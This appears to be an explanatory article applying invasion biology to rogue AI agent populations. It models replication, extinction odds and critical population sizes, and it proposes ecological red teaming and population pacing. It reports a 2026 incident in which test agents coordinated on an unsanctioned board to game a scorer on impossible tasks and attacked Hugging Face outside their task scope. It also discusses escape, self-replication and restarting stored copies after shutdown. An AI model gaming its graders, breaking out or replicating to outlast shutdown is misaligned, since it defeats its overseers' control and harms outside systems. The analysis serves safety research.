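# Carrying capacity and resource competition as limits on rogue AI agent populations

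## Rogue AI agents as a population, and the stages of a biological invasion

In ecology, the carrying capacity of an environment is the population size at which additions equal losses because food, space or some other resource has become scarce. The idea may also apply to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. Some agents can now break into other machines. If agents escaped human control and could start copies of themselves, they too would need resources, chiefly computing power, money to pay for it and machines to run on. Their number would depend on how fast they gained and lost these resources.

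Biologists have long studied a similar problem, namely what happens when people carry a species to a new region. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) made the comparison in TIME magazine in September 2026. A month later, *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), by two researchers at Harvard University and NTT Research, gave it a mathematical form. Claims in this area vary widely in how well they are supported. Some rest on counts of agents in real incidents. Others follow from equations and hold only if the equations' assumptions do. The least supported are claims that agents will behave in some way merely because weeds or rabbits do.

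### What an AI agent consists of

An agent is built around a model. The model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model responds to an input. They are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy and send. A language model on its own only produces text. Software around it, which engineers often call a scaffold, runs the commands that the model writes, feeds back the results and prompts the model for the next step. The scaffold usually also keeps notes and a log of past activity as a memory. All of this has to run on a machine, and a capable model needs one with powerful processors and enough memory to hold the weights.

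Agents differ in where the model runs. A self-hosted agent has its own copy of the model's weights and runs them on a machine it has access to. No company can switch off its model remotely, but the agent needs a large machine and the weights. The weights are easy to get for an open-weight model, because anyone can download them, but companies guard the weights of closed models.

A provider-dependent agent consists of instructions, memory and a small program that calls a company's model over the internet. It can run on almost any cheap computer because the heavy computing happens in the company's data centre. The company can stop the agent by closing its account, if someone recognises the account as a problem. An agent can also switch from one type to the other. If a provider-dependent agent lost its account, its instructions and memory could in principle move to an open-weight model on a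 machine of its own, or to another provider.

A rogue AI agent is one that acts and keeps running without the authorisation of any person responsible for it. An agent that does its owner's work badly is not rogue, and neither is one that a criminal launches and directs, because a person is still in charge of each. A rogue agent need not have any particular motive.

### What counts as one member of the population

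AI agents are harder to count than animals because software is easy to copy, move, pause and divide. Crawley and Tanaka define an AI population as a set of active AI systems, and a unit as one member. A system joins when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add units. They drew partly on models of botnets (networks of computers that an intruder controls remotely), which distinguish a compromised machine from one that has connected to the network. They also drew on replication tests, which check whether a newly installed system can repeat the installation itself.

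If a single agent copies its weights to a storage server, the population is still one, because the copy is a file that isn't running. The population is also still one if the agent takes control of ten of someone else's computers and leaves them idle, although it now has room to grow. It rises to two only when one of those computers runs a second system with the tools and budget to help with the next attempt to spread.

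Many agents divide a job among temporary subagents that report back to a controller. When the controller and its subagents act as one system, Crawley and Tanaka count them as one unit, so an agent with twenty subagents counts once. By the same reasoning, a subagent that kept operating independently after its controller had stopped would count as a separate unit.

An agent could add to the population without copying itself exactly, or at all. It could use someone else's account with a model provider to run another provider-dependent unit. It could acquire computing power and start a self-hosted unit there, using an open-weight model or closed weights it had taken. Or it could recruit an agent already running for another purpose.

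Whatever the route, the same accounting rule applies:

change in population = units added − units lost

Units are lost when they exhaust their budgets, lose access to their machines or accounts, or are shut down by defenders. A population of 100 that adds 15 units in a week and loses 20 ends the week at 95. Crawley and Tanaka base their growth equation on this subtraction of losses from additions. A laboratory demonstration of self-copying shows that additions are possible but usually provides little information about losses, so it is limited evidence that a population would grow.

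### The stages of an invasion

Invasion biology grew out of a monograph that the ecologist Charles Elton published in 1958. In a widely used scheme from 2011, Tim Blackburn and colleagues divided an invasion into transport, introduction, establishment and spread, with barriers that a species must pass. A caged parrot in a foreign city has passed the barrier of geography but not that of captivity. If it escapes, that is an introduction. Establishment requires escaped parrots to survive and breed well enough to maintain their numbers without further escapes. Spread requires their descendants to reach new places and cope with the conditions there.

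Most introductions fail at some stage. *Biological Invasions* (Pearson, 2024), an overview of the field, describes the "Ten's Rule", which Williamson and Fitter tested on early databases of plants and animals. Under this rule, about 10% of arriving species survive in the new region at all, about 10% of those form lasting populations, and about 10% of those become pests, which is one arriving species in a thousand. Later work on vertebrates put success at about 50% for each step, or one in eight. Because the rates differ so much between groups of organisms, and software has no comparable record of introductions, neither figure is a sensible guess for software.

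Part of the variation comes from propagule pressure, meaning the number of introductions and the number of individuals in each. Pearson points out that a steady supply of newcomers can keep a species in a place where it could not otherwise maintain its population, but the species disappears when the supply stops. A species that can replace its own losses stays without new arrivals and is much harder to control. Knowing who is supplying a group of AI agents is therefore important.

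### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what happened in detail in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Because of an oversight in the benchmark, some agents had received tasks that had no solution.

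On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Much of their effort went into trying to make the automated scorer pass them on impossible tasks. On 11 July, about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. Activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why so many had stopped at once.

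Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent in its systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. OpenAI announced the following week that its models were responsible.

These measurements have some known gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and collected about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI tools for much of the analysis, and they say these tools are often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small fraction of the activity.

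Crawley and Tanaka cite the incident as a case of recruitment, in which agents that were already running joined a group. On that reading, the message board had its own population, which grew within days from one agent to at most 1,200, counting all that ever took part. But all of those agents came from OpenAI's own test runs, and the company launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. In Pearson's terms, the population depended on outside supply and had not established itself. It faded when the runs ended.

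*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) defines terms for such events. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's computer system. Breaking out means leaving the environment that was supposed to contain the agent. Both have now happened, and the Hugging Face attack involved both. Sourbut still classes full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from the inside as hypothetical.

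Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) summarises two other incidents that had become public before he wrote. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented human identities while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. In the other, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks.

Set against the stages of an invasion, the record up to the end of October 2026 looks like this:

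| Stage | For a species | For AI agents | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | People carry individuals beyond the native range | People run a model on machines with a route to outside networks, or publish its weights | Routine |
| Introduction | Individuals arrive in the wild or get out of captivity | One or more units run outside authorised control | Agents have acted outside their test environments; full escape remains hypothetical |
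| Establishment | The population lasts without new arrivals | Units replace their own losses, with no new launches by people | No known case |
| Spread | Descendants occupy new areas | Units reach further machines, networks or providers and persist there | No known case |

The first row fits least well, because a model has no native range. The second depends on what counts as an introduction. The Hugging Face agents resemble animals that forage outside an open cage but still depend on their keeper for food, so they fall just short of an introduction.

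Reports from October 2026 are consistent with the last two rows. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a prediction made before anyone has observed a takeoff. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security company's summary of experiments by the AI developer Anthropic, notes that the research does not demonstrate a fully autonomous AI worm in the wild. Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), published at the end of the month, still treats self-replicating AI as a future development. The absence of reports is only moderate evidence, though. The OpenAI agents were editing the German wiki in May, but the public didn't learn of it until around the start of September, and a small population could probably go unreported for as long.

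### The objection to the word "rogue"

Several commentators think the word "rogue" misdescribes these events. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not run amok. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, takes a similar view in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. A person quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agents in a case involving Anthropic's models had done exactly what people told them to do. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, objects that the term lets companies avoid responsibility for what their products do. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had switched off some safeguards for the test, and that sceptics suspect alarming stories help the company raise money.

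The complaint about responsibility is fair, since people chose the task, reduced the safeguards and supplied the machines. The claim that agents merely follow instructions fits the Hugging Face case less well, because METR found agents that joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Defining rogue agents by authorisation avoids most of this dispute. By that definition, these agents were not rogue in the full sense, because although nobody had authorised the attack, OpenAI had authorised the runs.

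### Where agents differ from organisms

Agents can plan, unlike seeds, which land where the wind or a lorry takes them. On the message board, a single agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Those agents were planning how to cheat on a test, so the figures do not show how well agents would plan the growth of their own population, but they are a reason to distrust any estimate that treats arrivals as random.

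Agents also share knowledge much faster than a species spreads a useful trait, which passes mostly by inheritance over generations. One agent's discovery can reach all the others in a single message. Some agents on the board risked failing their own task to run experiments that would inform the group. Sharing information in writing also helped the investigators, who could read the agents' messages to each other.

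Some plants have seeds that can lie dormant in the soil for years. Similarly, an AI agent can stop and later resume from its stored files and memory. A paused agent is inactive and does not count as a unit, so a count of zero would not prove that a population was gone for good. This point is based on how software works, not on any recorded case of a rogue agent going dormant.

An agent's instructions and memory can move to a different AI model, whereas an animal keeps roughly the same genome for life. A shrinking population of agents might start to grow after such a change, without the generations of natural selection that a struggling species would need. Crawley and Tanaka's population model holds the mix of AI models and tools fixed as the population changes size, so it does not cover a population that upgrades itself.

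## Establishment: why most small populations die out

A population that gets no new members from outside lasts only if its members replace their own losses. Crawley and Tanaka begin with the simplest case, in which each unit tries to add others without help from the rest. Their model uses five quantities, all of which a chain of market stalls can illustrate. Each stall's owner bids every month for pitches at new markets.

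| Symbol | Meaning | Market stalls |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of units | 100 stalls |
| τ | Average time that one attempt takes | One month |
| q | Chance that one unit's attempt succeeds | 8% of bids succeed |
| κ | Average number of units that a success adds | A successful bid opens 3 stalls |
| μ | Fraction of units lost in the time of one attempt | 20% of stalls close each month |

### The growth condition for independent units

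In one interval the N units make N attempts. On average qN of these succeed, and each success adds κ units. Over the same time μN units disappear, so

expected change per interval = κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

The 100 stalls gain 24 and lose 20, which leaves 104 at the end of the month. If only 5% of bids succeeded, they would gain 15, lose 20 and end at 95. The population grows only if κq is larger than μ, or in other words if

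q > μ/κ

For the stalls, this threshold is 0.20/3, or about 6.7%. It does not depend on N, because doubling the number of stalls doubles both openings and closures. Independent units therefore have no critical population size. A critical size can arise when units cooperate, because the chance of success then depends on how many there are.

The population grows or shrinks exponentially, following N(t) = N(0)e^((κq − μ)t/τ). At 4% a month, the stalls would double in about a year and a half. This assumes that κ stays constant, so good pitches never run out. It also assumes that μ stays constant, so inspectors pay no more attention to a large chain than to a small one. If κ is no larger than μ, the population can't grow even when every attempt succeeds.

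Because μ covers the losses during one attempt, it also depends on how long an attempt takes. Agents that need twice as long to gain a new machine lose roughly twice as many units per attempt, and need roughly twice the success rate to replace them. These conclusions follow from the model's definitions, but nobody has measured q, κ and μ for a population of rogue agents.

### How a growing population can die out by chance

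The equation gives an average, which is a good guide to a population of thousands but not to a single stall, because one stall can't become 1.04 stalls. In its first month, it will probably win no bids, and it has a one in five chance of closing.

Biologists call this kind of luck demographic stochasticity. The US National Academies' *Establishment* (2002), a review chapter on how plants and plant pests gain a foothold in new regions, gives an example. If each individual has a 20% chance of surviving to reproduce, a population of 10 has about an 11% chance of dying out in a given year, while a population of 50 has a chance below 0.002%. Bad weather and other changes that affect all individuals at once are a separate risk, and can wipe out large populations too.

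A unit lasts 1/μ intervals on average (five months for a stall) and adds κq units in each interval, so it leaves R = κq/μ successors over its lifetime. For the stalls, R is 1.2. The growth condition is equivalent to R > 1.

Suppose that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for counts of independent events. With a mean of 1.2, about 30% of units leave no successor, 36% leave one and 34% leave two or more. Let s be the probability that the line started by one unit eventually dies out. This happens only if the lines of all its successors die out as well, which has probability s^k for k successors. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

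s = e^(1.2(s − 1))

The solution is s ≈ 0.69. (s = 1 also satisfies the equation, but the smaller solution is the correct one when R is above 1.) A single introduction therefore fails about 69% of the time, even though conditions favour growth. Ten independent introductions all fail with probability 0.69^10, or about 0.02, so at least one establishes with probability about 0.98. *How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan, 2016) applies the same reasoning to animals. If each founder has a probability p of starting a surviving line, N founders succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

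The same calculation for other values of R gives:

| R | One introduction dies out | At least one of ten establishes | Introductions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Always | Never | No number is enough |
| 1.05 | 91% | 63% | 31 |
| 1.2 | 69% | 98% | 8 |
| 1.5 | 42% | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | Over 99.9% | 2 |

Nearly all the risk comes early. At R = 1.2, a population that has reached 50 units has less than one chance in 100 million of dying out in this way, as long as its losses are independent. Small changes in the loss rate matter a lot when R is close to 1. If 24% of the stalls closed each month instead of 20%, R would fall to 1 and every chain would eventually disappear.

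The Poisson assumption overstates the newcomers' chances. The stalls rarely succeed but gain three at a time when they do, so their results vary more than the assumption implies. With the same R of 1.2, a single stall's line dies out about 90% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten independent stalls establishes is only about 65%. An agent that rarely gained access to new hardware, but could then start several units at once, would be in a similar position.

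### Propagule pressure

These calculations explain why biologists pay close attention to propagule pressure, which combines the size of introduced groups with the number of introductions. Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2005), in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion*, proposed it as a key to why some introduced populations fail and others succeed. Simberloff (2009), in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, argued that larger groups mainly reduce the risk of dying out by chance, while more introductions mainly reduce the risk that all the newcomers meet bad conditions.

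Some of the evidence comes from insects released to control pests. In Canadian programmes described in the National Academies chapter, about 9% of species became established when fewer than 5,000 individuals were released, compared with 79% when at least 30,000 were released. The species also differed in traits such as how fast they bred, so these records do not prove that the number released made the difference. The ecologist Fritzi Grevstad tested the effect directly with 92 releases of two leaf beetle species, in groups of 20, 60, 180 or 540. Larger groups established more often. When she released 20 egg-carrying females individually, only one founded a population that lasted the three years of the study.

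Experiments agree fairly well on how much the number of founders matters. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies, 11 of which were experiments with usable raw data. In those 11, ten times as many founders raised the odds of establishment about 11-fold, which would turn a 10% chance into one of about 55%. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 founders. Britton and Gozlan (2013), in *How many founders for a biological invasion?*, stocked ponds with an invasive fish. They needed 11 pairs to raise the chance of establishment above 95%, although one to five pairs sometimes established a population.

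It is less clear whether many small introductions work better than one large one. Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing propagule pressure*, set up 842 populations of flour beetles, each given 20 beetles in total, on poor food, expecting each generation to be 1.2 times the size of the last. After seven generations, about 98% of the populations that received four beetles in each of five generations were still alive, compared with about 80% of those that received all 20 at once. Part of the advantage came from later arrivals restarting populations that had died out, which happened in 104 of the 602 populations with repeated introductions. Three generations after the last arrival, the difference between the four-at-a-time and all-at-once groups was no longer statistically clear. In other experiments a single large release worked better, as expected for species whose members depend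 on each other.

The simple formula greatly underestimated the risk of extinction for Koontz's beetles. With R = 1.2 and 20 independent founders, it gives a risk below 0.1%, but about a fifth of the populations founded all at once died out. The formula leaves out that beetles need mates, eat one another's eggs and vary in how many they lay.

Releasing more individuals helps little where the environment is unsuitable. Duncan analysed releases of two dung beetle species in Australia. One species was released 293 times, in groups of 53 to 7,380 beetles, and climate almost entirely determined whether those releases succeeded. All 37 releases at the coolest sites failed and all 172 at the warmest succeeded, regardless of the number of beetles. For the other species, the number released mattered a lot because each beetle had only about a 0.2% chance of founding a lasting line. At that rate, the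 formula gives 60 beetles about an 11% chance of establishing a population and 2,000 beetles about a 98% chance.

Researchers disagree about how much founder numbers matter. In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, Moulton and Cropper (2019) found no trend in success across releases of 2 to 10 birds. Of the releases of two birds, 18 of 67 succeeded, compared with 4 of 17 releases of ten. In *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) replied that this range covered only 27% of the data and was too narrow to show an effect. When they analysed all 832 releases, larger groups clearly did better. Their reanalysis is more convincing because it uses all the data and allows for differences between species and locations. Blackburn and colleagues do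 agree that many introductions fail because people release birds in unsuitable places, where even a large group cannot last.

### The dispute over the tens rule

Success depends on numbers and conditions, so a single success rate is unlikely to fit all species. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) pooled 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the tens rule, which proposes that about 10% of species pass each stage of invasion. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates and about 50% of vertebrates passed each stage.

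Organisms that people released to control weeds were already an exception to the original rule. According to *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, 61% of them established themselves, partly because people released so many.

Location and time since introduction matter too. Pfadenhauer and Bradley studied more than 12,000 plant species, and NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024) summarises their results. About 20% of established species went on to become invasive, but the rate ranged from 7.2% on some mainlands to 33% on some tropical islands. In the north-eastern United States and nearby Canada it was 11.1%, so the old rule still works there. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, found that 5.3% of all ornamental plant species introduced to Hawaii had established in the wild,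 compared with 31% of those introduced more than 80 years earlier.

The tens rule is therefore best read as a rough average over particular species, places and periods. Estimating a similar rate for AI agents would also require counting failed introductions, most of which nobody is likely to notice. An agent that escaped, ran for an hour and then lost access to its machine might leave no public record.

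### Are AI introductions independent trials?

An agent needs no mate and cannot suffer from inbreeding, so there is little reason to expect the range of 10 to 100 founders to apply. Biological theory also predicts that asexual species can persist from fewer founders. Small agent populations can still die out by chance, because one agent on one machine can lose everything when an account closes.

The weakest assumption in applying this model to AI agents is that each agent's survival is independent of the others'. Agents that escape from the same laboratory probably share a model and got out through the same flaw, so whatever stops one may stop them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company can cut off every escaped agent at once, and that otherwise each agent has a 31% chance of founding a lasting population, as it would at R = 1.2. Ten escapes then produce at least one lasting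 population about 49% of the time. If each agent faced the same 50% risk separately, the figure would be about 82%.

The average number of surviving lines is the same in both cases, about 1.6, but a shared weakness makes it more likely that either all the lines fail or several survive together. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, found a similar effect in their equations for animals, where differences in site quality weaken the benefit of extra founders.

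By this reasoning, ten escapes from ten companies with different models would be more likely to leave at least one survivor than ten escapes from a single company, other things being equal. If the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had escaped, they would count as closer to one introduction than to 700, because they came from the same company's test runs. Both conclusions are inferences from the mathematics, and there is no data on escaped agents to test them.

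Spare copies could help the agents survive, because a shutdown is only a temporary loss if something restarts a stored copy. If half of all losses were reversed this way, μ in the stall example would fall from 20% to 10% and R would double to 2.4. Under the Poisson assumption, the risk that a single introduction dies out would drop from 69% to about 12%.

A file cannot restart itself, though. Another unit, a scheduled program or a person must restart it on a machine powerful enough to run the model. Copies therefore protect mainly against separate accidents, such as one machine failing while others keep running. They help much less when defenders close the flaw all the agents relied on, because a restarted agent would face the same obstacle.

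## Cooperation and the critical population size

In the model for independent units, each unit's prospects are the same in a small group as in a large one, but many animals' prospects depend on group size. In 1932 the ecologists W. C. Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver, which is toxic to them, survived longer in a group than alone. Biologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals do better, on average, in a larger population.

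The effect has a weak and a strong form. Suppose a population loses 20% of its members each year. If births add 25% when the population is small and 40% when it is large, the effect is weak, because a small population still grows, but more slowly. If births add 10% when the population is small, the effect is strong. A small population then shrinks while a large one grows, and a critical population size lies somewhere between them.

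### The spongy moth in North America

The spongy moth, which older papers call the gypsy moth, reached North America near Boston in 1869. Its adults live for only a few days, and the females of the European strain can't fly. Males find them by scent, which works poorly over long distances, so many females in a sparse population never mate.

Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, measured the resulting threshold, which they defined as the lowest density at which a local moth population was as likely to hold its numbers as to decline. They compared catches at the same places in successive years from 1996 to 2004, using records from a US government programme that sets out well over 100,000 scented traps a year. The threshold was 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. Populations in Ohio,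 Indiana and Illinois usually declined at every density, so they had no threshold. Within each region, the moth spread more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. In some years the effect nearly vanished in Wisconsin, and the researchers did not know why it varied so much.

Area matters as well as density, because moths that drift away from the edge of a small patch rarely find mates. In *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011) found that larger patches were more likely to survive to the next year in all 12 years they studied. Most patches needed an area between 1 and 100 square kilometres for an even chance of surviving. The researchers also considered chance, which explains the loss of small populations much less well than failure to find mates. Spongy moths lay so many eggs that, if mating were assured, the offspring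 of one fertilised female would have only about a 0.02% chance of dying out quickly.

*Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* describes how pest managers exploit this weakness. They scatter flakes of synthetic scent that send males on false trails, so fewer females mate.

### A model of cooperating agents

AI agents don't need mates, so an Allee effect among them would need another cause. Crawley and Tanaka propose that agents could search together for ways to add units. In their cooperative model, all N units work on one joint attempt in each interval, and the attempt succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ units for each existing member, or κN in total, while a fraction μ of the population is lost in the same interval. This gives

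expected change per interval = N(κp(N) − μ)

The population grows on average when p(N) is larger than p_crit = μ/κ. This is the same condition as for independent units, except that the chance of success now depends on N. The derivation of p(N) has three steps.

First, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching set of options, like a maze in which every junction offers B ways forward. If B is 2, searching one junction deeper doubles the number of paths and roughly doubles the work. The depth a search can reach therefore grows only with the logarithm of the work.

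Second, they assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the remaining failed cases. They chose this assumption for simplicity, and it does not follow from the maze picture. Together, the two assumptions mean the chance of failure falls as a power of the work done.

Third, they assume that useful work is proportional to the number of units, because the units explore different branches and share what they find. If a reference group of N_ref units succeeds with probability p_ref, then

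1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

The exponent β measures how much a group gains from extra members. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

As before, growth is possible only if κ is larger than μ, so the formula applies only when p_crit is below 1.

### A worked example

In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that a joint attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. The ratio of failure probabilities is 0.90/0.80 = 1.125. Raising this to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a critical population size of about 463.

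With β this small, doubling the group removes only about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. Even so, the group's fate changes as it grows. If the population loses 20% of its units in each interval and a success doubles its starting number (μ = 0.2 and κ = 1), the model gives:

| Units | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change in one interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −1.6 |
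| 100 | 15.6% | −4.4 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +21 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +816 |

The individual agents are equally capable in every row.

The critical population size is very sensitive to the inputs. If a better model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90. Losses also affect it, so defenders may be able to change it.

These figures are averages, which can mislead when the whole population depends on one attempt. At 463 units, the expected change is zero, but a typical run of five attempts has one success and four failures, which leaves about 341 units after the losses above. Rare runs with several successes raise the average. In this example, a typical population would start to grow only when about 27.5% of attempts succeeded, which takes roughly 7,800 units. The gap between 463 and 7,800 units would be much smaller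 if each success and each round of losses changed the population only slightly.

### If extra agents help less

Larger groups may not do proportionally more useful work. Crawley and Tanaka work through three alternatives, keeping the other numbers in the example the same.

| What happens to useful work | Which populations grow |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to N | Above about 463 |
| Agents duplicate work, so it rises as N^0.72 | Above about 1,714 |
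| A bottleneck makes it level off, on a scale of 1,500 units | Above about 550 |
| Crowding makes it fall beyond 1,500 units | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

Duplicated work only raises the threshold, but a bottleneck, such as one controller that has to check every result, can mean that no population is large enough to sustain itself. In the example, the chance of success never rises above about 23%, however many agents join. If β were below about 0.0259, that limit would be under the required 20% and populations of every size would shrink.

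Crowding adds an upper threshold at 2,610 agents. A population of 1,000 would grow towards that size and stop there, while one of 5,000 would shrink back towards it. This resembles a carrying capacity, but it results from the effort of coordinating more agents, not from a shortage of resources, which the model leaves out. It also requires crowding to be unavoidable, because if surplus agents could sit idle or form separate teams, useful work would level off instead of falling.

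The model makes an even more important assumption, that a successful attempt adds units in proportion to the group's size, as if every member could use what was gained. Finding a weakness shared by many machines might have that effect, but gaining one account with a fixed budget would not. If each success added the same number of units regardless of group size, then with the example's slowly rising p(N), larger groups would gain less per member and the takeoff threshold would disappear.

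### Evidence that larger groups succeed more often

Nobody has published measurements of p(N) for agents trying to add units to a population. To check that their curve is plausible, Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks. SEC-Bench Pro requires agents to demonstrate that they can exploit known software flaws, and BrowseComp tests difficult web searches. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro, compared with 74.3% in a setting that runs four agents by default.

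Across five levels of reasoning effort, the fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on SEC-Bench Pro and from 0.113 to 0.328 on BrowseComp. In the worked example, the first range would put the critical size from about 1,780 down to 88, and the second from about 45 down to 23. Each fit uses three points, one of which fixes the start of the curve, and OpenAI did not report how many trials the points are based on. The authors say that many other curves would fit and could give very different predictions for large groups. The results are compatible with the model but give little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

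Data on larger groups come from software engineering. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild complex programs in six hours without seeing the original code. The agents chose their own tasks and shared findings on a common board, with no central controller. On the five hardest tasks in the benchmark, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The researchers ran 1,024 agents on only one of the tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, where the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

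If these scores are treated as success probabilities, β from 1 to 1,024 agents is about 0.026 for the five-task average and 0.056 for pandoc, similar to the SEC-Bench Pro values. The comparison is rough, because passing 55% of the tests for a program is not the same as succeeding at 55% of attempts. The agents also had a workspace and messaging system that people built for them. A rogue population would have to set up its own and keep it running, although the OpenAI agents in July did create a message board.

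### When collaboration stops helping

Adding agents often makes results worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving both the same computing budget. The best kind of team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where members could research separate questions. The worst scored 70.0% lower on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Averaged over all tasks, teams did about as well as single agents.

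The most reliable predictor of whether extra agents helped was how well one agent did alone. If a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents tended to reduce performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues describe this threshold in the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the configurations they used to check it.

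Teamwork may not help even below 45%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested tasks that involve a conversation with a user, and a single agent was the better choice at every level of ability under a fixed simulator. The team was at a disadvantage because its planner could not see the tools that another member had to use.

These results do not directly contradict the population model, because they hold total computing power fixed, whereas a rogue population gains computing power with each unit it adds. The relevant comparison is between 1,000 agents and 16 agents with the same budget per agent, which gives the larger group a big initial advantage. *PACE* (2026) warns that apparent gains from teamwork may only reflect extra computing power unless the single agent used for comparison gets as much as the whole team.

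Kim and colleagues show that coordination requires much more reasoning. They estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent about seven. They tested teams of up to nine, so we cannot tell from their data what happens with hundreds. It is also unclear whether their findings for financial analysis or for the planning game apply better to replication. Searching for an opportunity divides easily among many agents, but gaining access, starting a new unit and checking that it works have to happen in order.

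### What a threshold would mean for testing

If the threshold is real, testing a small group cannot show that a large one is safe. In the worked example, a laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline, but would be wrong to conclude that 1,000 copies of the same agent would too. Tested groups are already much smaller than those in use. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for teams on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16.

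Group size can also change behaviour in ways that tests of small groups miss. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which pairs of agents win points by choosing the same word. In one case the agents individually preferred one word, but groups of six or more settled on the other. With another model and pair of words, simulations based on the model's measured choices showed that size continued to affect the outcome up to about 10,000 agents. The game does not involve replication, so it supports only the general point about group size.

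Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming" and "population pacing". In ecological red teaming, developers would test in controlled environments whether a population of agents could grow. They would measure how the population's success rate changes with its size, how many units a success adds and how quickly the population loses units. In population pacing, developers would increase the number of deployed agents gradually and keep it below the estimated threshold, repeating the estimate for each new generation of models.

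The critical size would be hard to estimate accurately. Suppose the laboratory in the example also tested 64 agents. The model predicts a success rate of about 14%, and after 300 attempts the standard error would still be about two percentage points. An observed rate of 16% would imply a critical size of about 170, and one of 12% would imply about 23,000. Testing as many agents as a developer intends to deploy would avoid this extrapolation but cost far more. The loss rate is also hard to estimate because outside a laboratory it depends on how hosting companies and other defenders respond, which developers can only guess at from a sealed test.

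Keeping the number of agents in each deployment below the threshold might not be enough either, because agents that escaped in separate incidents could in principle make contact over the internet and pool their work. Ten groups of 50 spongy moths scattered across a continent, by contrast, can't breed as one population of 500 because the groups can't find each other. The possibility that escaped agents would join up is inferred from how networks operate, and no one has observed it.

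## What replication experiments show about establishment

Since 2025, several research groups have used closed test networks to measure q, the chance that an attempt to add units succeeds. The early studies covered only parts of the process. By 2026, agents in these tests were breaking into machines, installing copies and sometimes starting the next generation without help.

### The first tests, in 2025

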